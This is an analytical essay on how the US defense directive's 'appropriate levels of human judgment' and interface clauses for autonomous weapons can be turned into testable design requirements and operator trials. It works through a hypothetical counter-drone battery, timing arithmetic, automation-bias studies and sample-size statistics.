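This is a good argument against one number for every weapon, but a weaker one against having numbers at all, since the department could set different levels for defensive guns, loitering munitions and tanks, and revise them as the technology changes. The 2018 paper already rejects this suggestion, arguing that rapid progress could make written standards obsolete soon after they appear.

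Open standards are also common in law. The rule that drivers must take reasonable care is meaningful even though it doesn't specify distances or times. The law of war forbids attacks expected to cause "excessive" harm to civilians, without setting a ratio of harm to military advantage. The 2018 paper makes a similar point about the Martens Clause, a treaty provision from 1899 that keeps general humanitarian principles in force where no specific rule applies. The International Court of Justice has called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology.

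But "reasonable care" became usable because courts applied it to thousands of accidents and published their reasons, so a driver's lawyer can look up what happened in similar cases. The department does not seem to have published any decision that applies "appropriate levels" to a particular design. Human Rights Watch reports that an official at a January 2023 briefing for advocacy groups would not say whether any weapon had been through senior review. Gregory Allen's defense of the policy for CSIS emphasizes how demanding that review is, with 11 additional requirements that each call for considerable evidence. He may well be right about the burden, but the next design team can't learn what counts as appropriate from earlier reviews unless it can find out how they came out.

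### Is "meaningful human control" more precise?

The main rival phrase is "meaningful human control," which the British advocacy group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Human Rights Watch considers it the strongest wording. The US government has consistently opposed it. In the 2018 paper, US officials wrote that people interpret "human control" differently and that control should not be "an end in itself." Just Security finds the two standards equally ambiguous.

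This seems right as a matter of vocabulary. "Meaningful" needs a definition as badly as "appropriate" does, and Human Rights Watch's 2018 statement lists both words among the qualifiers that governments had added to show that the control should be real. Horowitz's main objection, though, is that the phrase implies a level of supervision that many existing precision weapons don't meet. If so, it is specific enough to rule some weapons out, and his complaint is that it is too strict. Its supporters have also tried to define it in more detail. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, sets out graded levels of control based on research into how people supervise machines. A design team could at least use these to say which level its console provides.

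The 2023 directive moved further from the rival phrase by deleting several references to "control." An official told the advocacy groups that the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment." One deleted reference was to loss of control to unauthorized parties, such as through hacking, and had little to do with the operator's role. Human Rights Watch argued that control covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. This matters for interfaces because an operator might correctly judge an attack to be a mistake but have no way to stop it, or might press "approve" every two seconds without exercising judgment.

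The directive's on-off clause supplies part of the physical act, though for a missile that nobody can recall it is useful only before launch.

### What the phrase would forbid

Both sides' claims can be tested by asking which designs the phrase clearly rules out. The answers below follow the official reading.

| Design | Forbidden? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Software starts an attack that no person has authorized | Yes | There is no human decision to use force |
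| The launch screen hides the search area and the types of target | Almost certainly | The person launching cannot make an informed decision |
| An operator has 2.5 seconds to approve each strike | It depends | This may be acceptable if someone made an informed decision earlier, but not if the approval is the only judgment |
| One operator supervises twelve weapons | Unclear | The answer depends on the targets, the pace and the display |
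| Nobody can recall the missile after launch | No | Horowitz treats authorization and launch as sufficient |

So it is an exaggeration to say that any design could pass. The phrase excludes a weapon that starts a war on its own, and it very probably excludes one whose operator launches it blind. These exclusions restrict little, since few commanders would want either weapon. Some of the firmest limits come from neighboring clauses. For example, the ban Scharre finds on weapons unbounded in time and geography comes from the engagement limits and does not depend on what "appropriate" means.

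The third row may be the most useful to a design team. A console with an approve button could still fail the official standard if the operator has no time to think. To demonstrate that such a console meets the standard, a program office would have to identify the decision in which the operator exercises judgment and show what the operator knew when making it.

The example of twelve weapons comes from Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, which asked in 2013 whether one operator could supervise that many and still meet the standard. They conceded that a concrete definition would be difficult to write at that stage. Hypothetical numbers show why the question has no general answer. If each weapon finds a possible target every two minutes, twelve weapons produce one every ten seconds on average, and an operator who needs 15 seconds to assess each target will fall steadily behind. With six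 weapons, a target appears every 20 seconds on average and the same operator can generally keep up, although two targets arriving together would still cause trouble. Twelve weapons might be acceptable if the targets are incoming missiles over open sea and a commander has already decided to shoot at all of them.

A program office could do this calculation for its own weapon, but "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not specify whether 15 seconds is enough time to think, or whether the operator has to assess each target. This leaves open whether the interface clauses can supply measurable limits.

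Congress may make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that keeps the phrase and lists required features. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill was only a committee draft, and the meaning of "adequate" would itself be disputed.

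Still, a reviewer could check a console against most of that list. The ship's gun would probably pass if it had good displays and records. Horowitz's missile would be harder to pass because nobody can intervene after launch. Lawmakers would have to exempt such missiles, count calling off the launch as intervention, or ban a kind of weapon that the official reading of the phrase allows.

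## Turning the interface clauses into design requirements

"Readily understandable" is too vague to build or test against, so a program office first has to turn the interface clauses into requirements for particular functions, displays and controls. A sensible order is to list the weapon's functions, decide what the operator has to see, specify how each function starts and stops, and then word every requirement so that a bad design would fail it.

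The example here is an invented weapon that protects a base by launching interceptors at attacking drones. It is similar to the imaginary missile battery but smaller, and it has the same two modes: semi-autonomous approval and operator-supervised automatic. The Pentagon wants real weapons of this kind quickly. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo that tells officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction." Under such pressure, a program office may be tempted to just paste the directive's words into the contract.

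### Who does what in each mode

The directive's example suggests a display that separates the operator's actions from the system's. Designers need a list of those actions before they can design the display. For the drone battery, the list might look like this.

| Function | Approval mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and track drones | System | System |
| Label tracks hostile, friendly or unknown | System, with operator corrections | System, with operator corrections |
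| Choose targets | Operator | System, within preset limits |
| Launch | System, after operator approval | System, unless the operator stops it |
| Stop further launches | Operator | Operator, or system at a preset limit |
| Change modes | Operator | Operator |

The modes differ most in choosing targets and launching, so the mode label on the screen has to explain both. The list also reveals decisions that nobody has made yet, such as whether an interceptor should turn away if an operator relabels a drone as friendly after launch.

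The last row needs checking against the software. The directive defines a "state transition matrix," which describes how a system can move from one operating state to another. If the battery's matrix allows it to enter automatic mode by itself, the table is wrong. Systems can be designed to do this. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cites a US Air Force report on "flexible autonomy," in which control can shift to the machine when a person has too little time to decide or loses contact. The third interface clause requires procedures for operators to activate functions, but it does not prohibit the system from activating them too. A program office that wants only people to turn on automatic mode has to include that in its requirements.

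Operators should also have a say in the list. In studies of reconnaissance drones that Puscas describes, operators wanted to "fly the camera" and cared little about flying the aircraft, so designers worked on interfaces that removed direct control of roll, pitch and yaw. The drone battery's crew probably wants to keep friendly aircraft safe and would be happy to let the software control the radar beam.

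### What the operator has to see

The second clause requires "transparent feedback on system status" without listing what status includes. For this battery, a reasonable list has six items:

- the firing mode, in words that describe what the system will do
- the target it is attacking and the one it will attack next
- how confident the software is in each label
- the time left before it fires, or before an approval comes too late
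- any fault that affects detection, classification or firing
- whether the data link works, and how old the picture is

Puscas uses the researcher Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A map of drone symbols helps mainly with the first level. Showing the time left before firing helps with the third, but each mode needs a different countdown. The operator has to know when the battery will launch in automatic mode, and the last moment at which an approval would still work in approval mode.

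Confidence is the hardest item to specify. A label of "90 percent hostile" helps only if about nine in ten tracks with that label are hostile, and Puscas notes, citing the US National Academies, that an AI system's ability to calibrate its functions is difficult to quantify. The directive also splits the job of drafting requirements. The under secretary who oversees testable requirements for the non-AI parts has to work with the department's chief AI officer on those that put the department's AI ethical principles and responsible AI strategy into practice. This split is awkward for a confidence display because the number comes from AI but the screen showing it is a non-AI part. A careful office would write one requirement for showing the number and another for how accurate it has to be.

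A lost link is dangerous because a frozen picture can make it look as if nothing new is happening in the sky. The display should mark old data as old. It should also show the operator in advance what the launcher will do if the link drops, since it may not be able to receive that information afterwards.

Puscas warns that people may misread "readily understandable" as a call for simplicity. Designers might simplify because six items for each of many tracks could overcrowd a small screen, but many of the specialists in her study think a simple display can just hide a system's complexity from its users. A single green light marked "SYSTEM OK" would be easy to read, but it could stay green in heavy rain while the classifier mistakes birds for drones. Puscas lists cues about the automation's limits among the things an interface should show, so the battery might need a warning when conditions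 are outside those its classifier can handle.

### How each function starts and stops

"Deactivate" could mean at least three things on the counter-drone battery. The operator might want to stop further launches, call off interceptors already in the air, or shut down the whole system. Each action needs its own name and procedure. A crew that means only to stop launches but shuts down the whole system loses its view of the drones during an attack.

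Entering automatic mode should also take more effort than holding fire. Requiring two deliberate actions to enter the mode would guard against accidental activation. One action should be enough to hold fire, because an operator who has just recognized a friendly aircraft has no time for a confirmation box. Holding fire also carries a risk, because drones flying at 40 meters per second get 40 meters closer for every second the operator hesitates.

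Puscas includes support for changing modes, especially for a return to manual control, among the requirements for highly automated systems. An operator who stops the automatic mode halfway through an attack has to take over when some drones are down, some have interceptors on the way, and some are coming in with nothing aimed at them. The screen should immediately sort the tracks into those groups. Without that display, a working hold-fire button would meet only a narrow reading of the third clause, because the operator would have to reconstruct the battle from memory.

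### Wording that a test can fail

*Human Systems Integration Requirements Pocket Guide* (Simpkiss, 2009) gives Air Force staff eight criteria for a good requirement, including that it be measurable, attainable, unambiguous and based on a real operational need. A good requirement has a threshold, which is the minimum acceptable value, and an objective, which is the value beyond which improvement brings no further military benefit, along with a rationale for both numbers.

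The guide tells writers never to use "comfort" as a requirement. Instead, they should name the harm that discomfort causes, such as blisters or restricted movement that make people perform worse. A requirement based on "readily understandable" should likewise name the mistake that a confusing display would cause, and specify how rare that mistake must be and how quickly an operator must reach the right answer.

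Turning the interface clauses into design requirements is hard. The guide's model requirement, which a senior military council had approved, is for a display that troops wear on patrol. They must be able to read it by day and night, and at night it must have no visible signature from 10 to 50 meters away. According to the rationale, the display's light matters little beyond 50 meters because night-vision goggles already give off light that far, and troops stop using the display within 10 meters of an enemy. The distances are well specified, but the readability requirement has no time limit, error rate or number of users, so the part about understanding is no more testable than the directive is.

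The table gives a weak and a testable version of each clause for the drone battery.

| Clause | Weak requirement | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Readily understandable | "The display shall be intuitive." | "With eight tracks on screen, at least 19 of 20 trained operators shall correctly state, within 2 seconds of seeing a highlighted track, its label and whether the system will fire at it without further input." |
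| Transparent feedback on status | "The system shall keep the operator informed." | "The display shall show any change of firing mode, fault that prevents firing or loss of the data link within 0.5 second, without a request, until the condition ends." |
| Clear procedures to activate and deactivate | "The system shall have a clear hold-fire procedure." | "From any screen, a trained operator in protective gloves shall be able to stop further launches with one action. No interceptor shall launch more than 0.5 second after that action." |

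A contractor could satisfy any of the weak versions by declaring the design intuitive, informative and clear. Under the testable versions, the display fails if 18 operators get the answer right and two don't. How to choose the operators and run the trial is a separate subject, but without wording like this there would be nothing to test.

The placement of an interface requirement in the paperwork also matters. In the documents that Simpkiss describes, performance attributes have thresholds and objectives. A later section on "other system attributes" should have neither, and a brief mention of a human-related concern is usually enough there. An interface requirement placed in that section can lose its threshold and objective even if nobody meant to weaken it.

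### Where designers find numbers

The main source of design requirements is Military Standard 1472, the department's design standard for human engineering. Intertek Inform's sales listing, *MIL-STD-1472 Revision H:2020* (2020), gives Revision H, dated September 15, 2020, as the current edition. EverySpec's archive page, *MIL-STD-1472 Rev. G_CHG-1*, lists nothing newer.

Some of MIL-STD-1472's rules can serve directly as design requirements. Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022), an audit of a design toolkit for space software, reproduces many of them. Letters and symbols must take up at least 2.9 milliradians of the viewer's field of view, or about 6 millimeters in height on a screen 2 meters away. For someone in a protective mask, the minimum doubles to about 12 millimeters. Error messages must appear within 0.2 second of the system detecting the error, and any delay of more than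 1 second requires a status message.

These numbers help, but a program office needs more than the standard. An expert whom Puscas interviewed said that details such as color and font size, although important, are "not the place to start." The standard can also be too loose for a weapon. It requires information about operating modes to be available "either automatically or by request," so a console that hid the firing mode in a menu could comply with that item. A separate item requires the display to name "special modes," which would help if the office counted automatic fire as one.

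The standard also sets maximum response times for critical systems, including fire control. Astro's audit marks that item "not applicable" to its toolkit, with the explanation that such items are often the application developer's responsibility. A team could therefore build its console from components that comply with dozens of rules and still have nobody working on response times, the requirement that matters most when drones are approaching.

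The Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* page, which still cites the department's instruction on the subject, number 5000.95, describes a process for trading off seven concerns, including human factors engineering, manpower and training. An engineer would use it to decide whether a console needs a better screen or a second operator. For contractors, SAE International's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023) sets out the planning and design activities a company should carry out. It numbers each "shall" statement so that a program office can pick the ones it needs.

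The directive's reference list includes neither Military Standard 1472 nor Instruction 5000.95. It includes Directive 5000.01, which requires programs to plan early for human systems integration, but the text cites that document only on legal matters. Program offices have other reasons to use these standards, but a console that breaks a rule in Military Standard 1472 does not necessarily violate Directive 3000.09.

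### Eight drones in 30 seconds

Suppose eight drones approach the base together at 40 meters per second. The battery detects them at 1,500 meters and has to stop them by 300 meters. They cover those 1,200 meters in 30 seconds. Tracking and classification take the first 6 seconds, which leaves 24. One operator who considers each drone separately has 3 seconds per drone.

The general calculation is:

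time per drone = ((detection range − stopping range) ÷ speed − processing time) ÷ number of drones

This average is generous because it ignores the interceptors' flight time. If the last interceptor needs 4 seconds to reach its target, the average falls to 2.5 seconds. If the drones fly twice as fast, it falls to 1.1 seconds even when interceptor flight time is still ignored.

An excellent console could show the operator the mode in plain words on the screen, give every track a label and a countdown, and stop all launches with one press. It would pass all three testable requirements in the table and, by any fair reading, satisfy the three interface clauses.

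But the first requirement allows the operator 2 seconds to read each track, which leaves 1 second to decide and act. That is enough time to agree with the software but hardly enough to disagree with it. If one track looks odd and the operator spends 10 seconds asking the control tower whether a friendly drone is out, the other seven tracks share the remaining 14 seconds. That gives the operator 2 seconds for each, which is only enough time to read it.

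The mode changes only what happens when the operator runs out of time. The remaining drones get through in approval mode, while in automatic mode the battery fires at them, including any it has labeled wrongly.

Good interface practice can even make the time pressure worse. Military Standard 1472 requires users to acknowledge entries with irreversible or potentially destructive consequences before the system carries them out. This requirement seems to cover launching an interceptor. If each acknowledgment takes 1 second, eight launches require 8 seconds of acknowledgments, a third of the available time.

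None of the three interface duties concerns time, and the rule on appropriate levels of human judgment doesn't specify an amount of time either. But there is still a good argument that this console doesn't comply, and a program office should take it seriously. The sentence that introduces the duties gives their purpose as "informed and appropriate decisions," and an operator with 1 second to think is not making an informed decision.

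### Ways to find more time

The program office can change the battery, the crew or the decision. The table shows how much time each change gives if nothing else changes.

| Remedy | Calculation | Time for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 ÷ 8 | 3 seconds |
| Two operators with four drones each | 24 ÷ 4 | 6 seconds |
| Detection at 3,000 meters | (67.5 − 6) ÷ 8 | 7.7 seconds |
| One approval for the whole group | 24 ÷ 1 | 24 seconds |
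| Limits set beforehand | A commander decides before the attack | As long as planning allows |

Giving each operator fewer targets is the simplest remedy and probably the most expensive, because the base has to staff the extra consoles all day for an attack that may last half a minute. The operators also need to know who has which drone. The alternative is to let the software handle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to the operator. Puscas describes a similar idea, "dynamic task allocation," in which people get the riskiest and most morally important tasks. If two drones were doubtful, the operator would have 12 seconds for each. But the software also decides which cases are doubtful, so the operator would never review a friendly drone that it labeled hostile with high confidence.

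Earlier warning helps everyone, but each extra second per drone requires another 320 meters of detection range. The battery also has to recognize what it detects. Simpkiss tells requirements writers to ask whether a weapon's identification system works at least as far as the weapon can shoot. If the battery detects objects at 3,000 meters but can't classify them until 1,500, the operator gets time to call the tower but no extra time to judge the labels.

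With group approval, the operator makes one decision, which is whether the eight drones are a single hostile group. The directive can be read to allow this, because a particular flight of enemy aircraft can be a specific target group, and a battery that attacks only the group its operator approved could still be semi-autonomous. Eight drones in formation seem to qualify as such a group, but the case is harder if they converge from different directions.

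If a friendly aircraft flies into a formation of eight drones after the operator approves the group as a target, the software might treat it as part of the group. The system should therefore be required to fix the group's membership at the moment of approval, hold any new track for a separate decision, and let the operator remove one drone without canceling approval for the others. The display should also highlight any drone that behaves differently from the rest, such as one flying more slowly.

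Setting limits beforehand moves most of the judgment out of the 30 seconds. A commander might allow automatic fire only in the northern sector, only below a certain height, and only for the next 20 minutes, when no friendly flights are due. Puscas counts limits on the weapon and on where people use it as forms of human control, alongside supervision during use. But a medical helicopter can arrive unannounced, and she notes that operators may have to step in when events "invalidate planning assumptions." The console would need to show the limits and when they expire. A cap of eight launches would also help, since the battery would then have to stop for the operator's approval. Work's CNAS paper similarly suggests adding points for human observation and guidance partway through an automated sequence, where feasible and valuable.

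The best design for this battery probably combines limits set in advance with a single decision about the group. The limits keep the battery from firing where friendly aircraft are likely to be, so the operator can spend the 24 seconds on the question that only someone watching the attack can answer. More operators would still help with scattered drones. None of these measures makes the classifier's labels more accurate, so an operator with 24 seconds could still approve the wrong targets if the classifier is bad.

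### How much the clauses decide

Critics charge that the directive is too vague to constrain anything. For the interface clauses, this is about half right.

The clauses specify what every design has to address and who must be able to understand it. An interface that only its developers understand fails the first clause. A console that never shows the firing mode would fail on any reasonable reading, because it gives no useful feedback on status. So would one whose shutdown procedure appears only in a maintenance manual, because it gives operators no clear way to deactivate anything.

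Soft wording is not unusual in this field. Military Standard 1472, for example, includes the rule that prompts "shall be clear and understandable." Unlike the directive, however, the standard also has hundreds of pages of detail, including letter heights and response times.

That leaves the program office with most of the important decisions. In the drone example, the enemy chooses the speed and number of drones, but the office largely determines the detection range, the processing time, how many operators share the work, and whether they approve drones singly or as a group. The interface clauses don't specify any of these, or the 2 seconds or the 19 operators out of 20, so an office could meet the clauses with a different console and far less time for operators to think.

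A testable requirement can still be too lenient. Suppose an office gives operators 60 seconds to work out what the battery will do because the prototype's users needed 55, but the drones would arrive half a minute before that limit. A system could fail a test of that requirement, and the wording meets all of Simpkiss's recommendations except having a good reason for the number. The interface clauses do not require a written rationale, but one that starts from the attack would expose the problem because any reader could redo the arithmetic.

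## Testing whether operators understand the weapon

The directive requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators," so evidence about anyone else, including the engineers who built the console, is indirect. A program office can require that at least 19 of 20 trained operators read the drone battery's display correctly, but it must then find the operators, train them and run the trial.

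The strongest evidence of whether operators understand a weapon usually comes from operational testing. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explains how this differs from developmental testing. Contractors and the government run developmental tests to get feedback on a design. Before full-rate production, the government runs operational tests to find out whether the system works in realistic conditions. Ideally, developmental testing reveals a confusing mode label while it is still cheap to change, and operational testing then shows whether ordinary crews understand the finished console.

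### Running the trial

The operators in the test should come from the units that will receive the weapon and have the same spread of experience as those units. Instructors who have used the prototype for a year might easily understand a display that confuses a new crew. The operators also need the same training that crews in the field will get, including the same course, length and handbook. If crews will often go two months between the course and their first attack, some of the testing should take place about two months after the course.

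The engagements have to be realistic too. For the drone battery, most runs might be ordinary attacks by eight drones in 30 seconds. Others should include a friendly drone among the attackers, a bird that the software labels hostile, a frozen data link, or a change of mode just before the attack. The operators shouldn't know which kind of run is coming.

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a human-factors method, the tester freezes the simulation at moments the operator can't predict and blanks the screen. The tester then asks which mode the battery is in, which track it will attack next, and what it will do in the next five seconds if the operator does nothing. A computer compares the answers with the system's log.

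Blanking the screen before asking questions tests whether the operator took in the information while busy with something else. Questions asked with the screen visible test whether the operator can read the display. The battery needs both kinds of test, because an operator who can read the mode label when asked may still not notice it during an attack.

Freezes interrupt the engagement, and operators may start memorizing answers to questions they expect. A sensible plan uses few freezes per run and includes some runs without freezes to measure reaction times.

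### What to measure

| Measure | How testers get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Situation-awareness questions (SAGAT) | Freeze the simulation and score the answers against the log | Interrupts the task |
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | A questionnaire after the run | Operators may not know what they missed |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | Ratings after the run of mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration | Relies on memory and has no natural pass mark |
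| Time to override | Time from the first visible sign of a mistake to the action that stops the weapon | An average can hide slow operators |
| Wrong approvals | Share of mistaken attacks that the operator approves or fails to stop | Needs plenty of machine mistakes |
| Wrong refusals | Share of valid attacks that the operator blocks | May reflect caution instead of confusion |

The override clock should start when the display first shows that something is wrong. If it starts when a tester shouts "stop," it measures only how fast people press a button. Averages can also hide dangerous delays. If 19 operators stop a launch in 2 seconds and one takes 12, the average is only 2.5 seconds, but in the slow case the drones have traveled 480 meters and the battery has probably fired.

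Testers should always report the two error rates together, each with its own denominator. Suppose the software labels 100 tracks hostile and is wrong about five. An operator who approves every attack is right 95 percent of the time but approves all five wrong ones, so the wrong-approval rate is 100 percent. Refusing every attack would bring that rate to zero, but it would also block the 95 correct attacks and leave the base undefended.

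### Do transparent displays help?

The directive requires "transparent feedback," and a natural way to comply is to show the operator more of what the software is doing and why. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested this with people acting as operators in charge of several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight missions at each level, outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the agent's advice wrong.

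Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not increase. This is encouraging for the directive because an approval step exists largely to catch mistakes that the machine lacks the information to detect. But playing an operator is different from serving on a trained crew, and the adviser was wrong in three cases out of eight, an error rate few militaries would accept in a fielded system.

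More recently, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 qualified Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, each aviator watched warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a moving circle on target and managed fuel, all at once. Software could take over any of these tasks and performed them moderately well. In half the runs, a transparent display showed the software's estimate of the aviator's workload and its thresholds for stepping in. In the other half, the aviator saw only the automation switches. The software either suggested a takeover or imposed one. Each aviator did a ten-minute run with each of the four combinations of display and takeover method.

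The clearest finding is that aviators understood more when they, rather than the software, decided to automate tasks. They averaged about 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.64, on comprehension questions asked while the simulation was paused, such as which tasks had been automated. The difference is partly because people remember a switch they flipped themselves, but it still supports requiring that only people can turn on the battery's automatic mode.

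The aviators' ratings of their own understanding barely differed, at about 4.3 and 4.4 on a seven-point scale. A program office relying on a questionnaire would have missed the problem, so operators' reports that a display is clear are weak evidence that they understand it.

The finding on transparency is harder to use. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload and reduced both comprehension and the ability to predict what would happen next. They recommend opaque displays by default. However, their own table of averages supports only part of this. Comprehension was a little lower with the transparent display, at about 0.70 against 0.78, but the prediction score was more than twice as high, at 0.63 against 0.29. The workload questionnaire gave about 61 out of 100 for both. Unless the table contains an error, the extra panel helped with some things and hurt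 with others. (One of the prediction questions was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which has little to do with flying.)

The two experiments also tested different kinds of transparency. The agent in the 2016 experiment gave participants information about a choice they had to make. Much of the Army panel showed the software's estimate of the aviator's workload while the aviator was already busy with four tasks. Neither result shows whether a confidence score or a countdown would help the crew of a drone battery. An office that adds such a feature should test the console with and without it.

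### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. At a weapon console, automation bias leads to wrong approvals and algorithm aversion leads to wrong refusals.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn studied automation bias and algorithm aversion in about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change theirs.

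People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. They did so 25 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. If they are right, testers should record what each operator knows about AI, since a group of only enthusiasts or only novices could give a misleading result.

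Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, though, because the advice was often right. The participants also did barely better than chance, correctly identifying an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, when guessing would be expected to get 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. A trained operator should have better grounds for disagreeing, so we can infer little from the percentages about how often weapon crews would defer to a machine.

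In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The cadets also scored higher on the practice task, with 77 percent correct against 52, but the gap in switching remained after adjusting for practice scores.

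Wrong refusals were about equally common in the two groups, at roughly 45 percent of trials, but that figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they limited the analysis to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet their total of 516 cadet trials is about what all the easier rounds with AI advice would produce (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 percent). If the analysis included all of those rounds, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer would have counted as rejecting good advice. Testers can avoid this problem by counting agreement separately.

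The experiment is good evidence that results from the general public may exaggerate automation bias among people with military education, but it is weaker evidence about weapon crews. The cadets were volunteers from an introductory course who looked at still pictures, with no training on a particular weapon and nobody's life at stake. The only automation-bias error they could make was to follow bad advice. The experiment did not test for the more dangerous error in the battery's automatic mode, which is to do nothing while the battery fires at a friendly aircraft.

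Real weapons may also produce more automation bias than experiments do, because their automation should be accurate more often. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, reported that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has watched the battery label 500 tracks correctly may hardly look at the next one.

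### How many operators are enough

Suppose 60 operators each read the display once and nobody makes a mistake. It is tempting to conclude that the display is nearly perfect. But if the true misreading rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misreadings in *n* independent trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If one operator in 20 misreads a display, the chance of a perfect score in 60 trials is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a perfect score rules out misreading rates above about 4.9 percent, but not lower rates. The table gives this limit for other sample sizes.

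| Independent trials with no misreadings | Highest true rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If operators make no mistakes, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the highest plausible error rate. A single mistake raises that limit noticeably. With one misreading in 60 trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7.7 percent. Showing a rate under 1 percent would take about 475 trials with one misreading, compared with 300 with none.

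The requirement that 19 of 20 operators read the display correctly is clear, and a display can fail it, but a pass with one mistake is still compatible with a true misreading rate of almost 22 percent. The test would also reject a good design, with a true misreading rate of exactly 5 percent, about a quarter of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one operator in 20 misreads the display, the program office would need to test at least 59 operators and find no mistakes.

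An office with few trained operators might instead run six of them through 50 trials each and report 300 trials. This is invalid because the formula assumes independent trials, and answers from the same person are not independent. Suppose one operator in ten thinks "AUTO" means that the battery tracks targets automatically but waits for approval to fire, and so misreads the label every time. If everyone else always reads it correctly, the true misreading rate is 10 percent. The chance that a group of six includes nobody with the misconception is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, so the office would record 300 trials without an error more than half the time.

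More trials with the same six people would help find occasional slips, but only testing more people can reveal a misconception that none of the six has. A test would need 29 operators to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one with that misconception.

Usually the answers from one person are similar without being identical. Statisticians then estimate how many independent trials the data are worth:

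effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (trials per person − 1) × correlation)

The correlation runs from 0, if one answer reveals nothing about the same person's next answer, to 1, if all of a person's answers are the same. Even with a modest correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials are worth only about 51. The cadet experiment had the same issue, with 2,360 trials from 236 people. Kahn and colleagues allowed for it in their main statistical model, where the difference between cadets and the public was still significant but less overwhelmingly so than in a simple comparison of trials. (The model also differed in other ways, so clustering may not be the whole reason.)

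Wrong approvals are even harder to measure, because they can happen only when the machine makes a mistake. If the battery mislabels one track in 100, testers need about 30,000 tracks, or 3,750 attacks of eight drones each, to get 300 chances for a wrong approval. Testers can plant mistakes in a simulator instead, but operators who see frequent mistakes will become more suspicious than they would be in the field. The best compromise is probably to test many operators, showing each one a long run of correct labels with one or two planted mistakes.

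Some weapons will never have 300 operators, or even 59. A smaller test is still useful, because a very confusing display will usually mislead several people in a group of 20, but it limits what the office can claim. If 30 operators make no mistakes, the office can claim only that the misreading rate is below about 10 percent, and whoever approves the weapon can decide whether that is good enough.

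### What the department tells its testers

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It cites Directive 3000.09 as one of its authorities and requires test plans to satisfy the directive where it applies. Testers must evaluate usability, including interfaces, and users' instructions. They must also evaluate how well users can "predict and interpret" the system's actions, even outside its expected performance range, and whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent harm.

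This is much closer to a usable test of "readily understandable" than anything in the directive. Freezing the exercise to ask what the battery will do next tests whether the operator can predict its actions, and a run with a planted mistake tests whether the operator can react. The vague interface clauses are therefore less of an obstacle to testing than they first appear.

However, the manual does not set a minimum number of operators, a maximum error rate or a time limit. It lists "workload" among the things to measure, but defines it as how much work the system can handle. Elsewhere it calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. A test with six operators and no workload questionnaire could probably comply.

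The manual also has a narrower scope than the interface clauses. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. It might therefore not fully cover a console that uses a language model to summarize the battle, and it might not fully cover a semi-autonomous missile with hand-written software either. The interface clauses cover both.

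The department issued two guidebooks on developmental testing in 2025. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), published in February, describes testing of human-systems integration, human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust" (trust that matches the system's actual reliability) as critical to avoiding costly rework. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in September, addresses the challenges of testing systems with little or no involvement by human operators. GAO points out, however, that the department's test guidance is generally optional, unlike its test policies, which require action.

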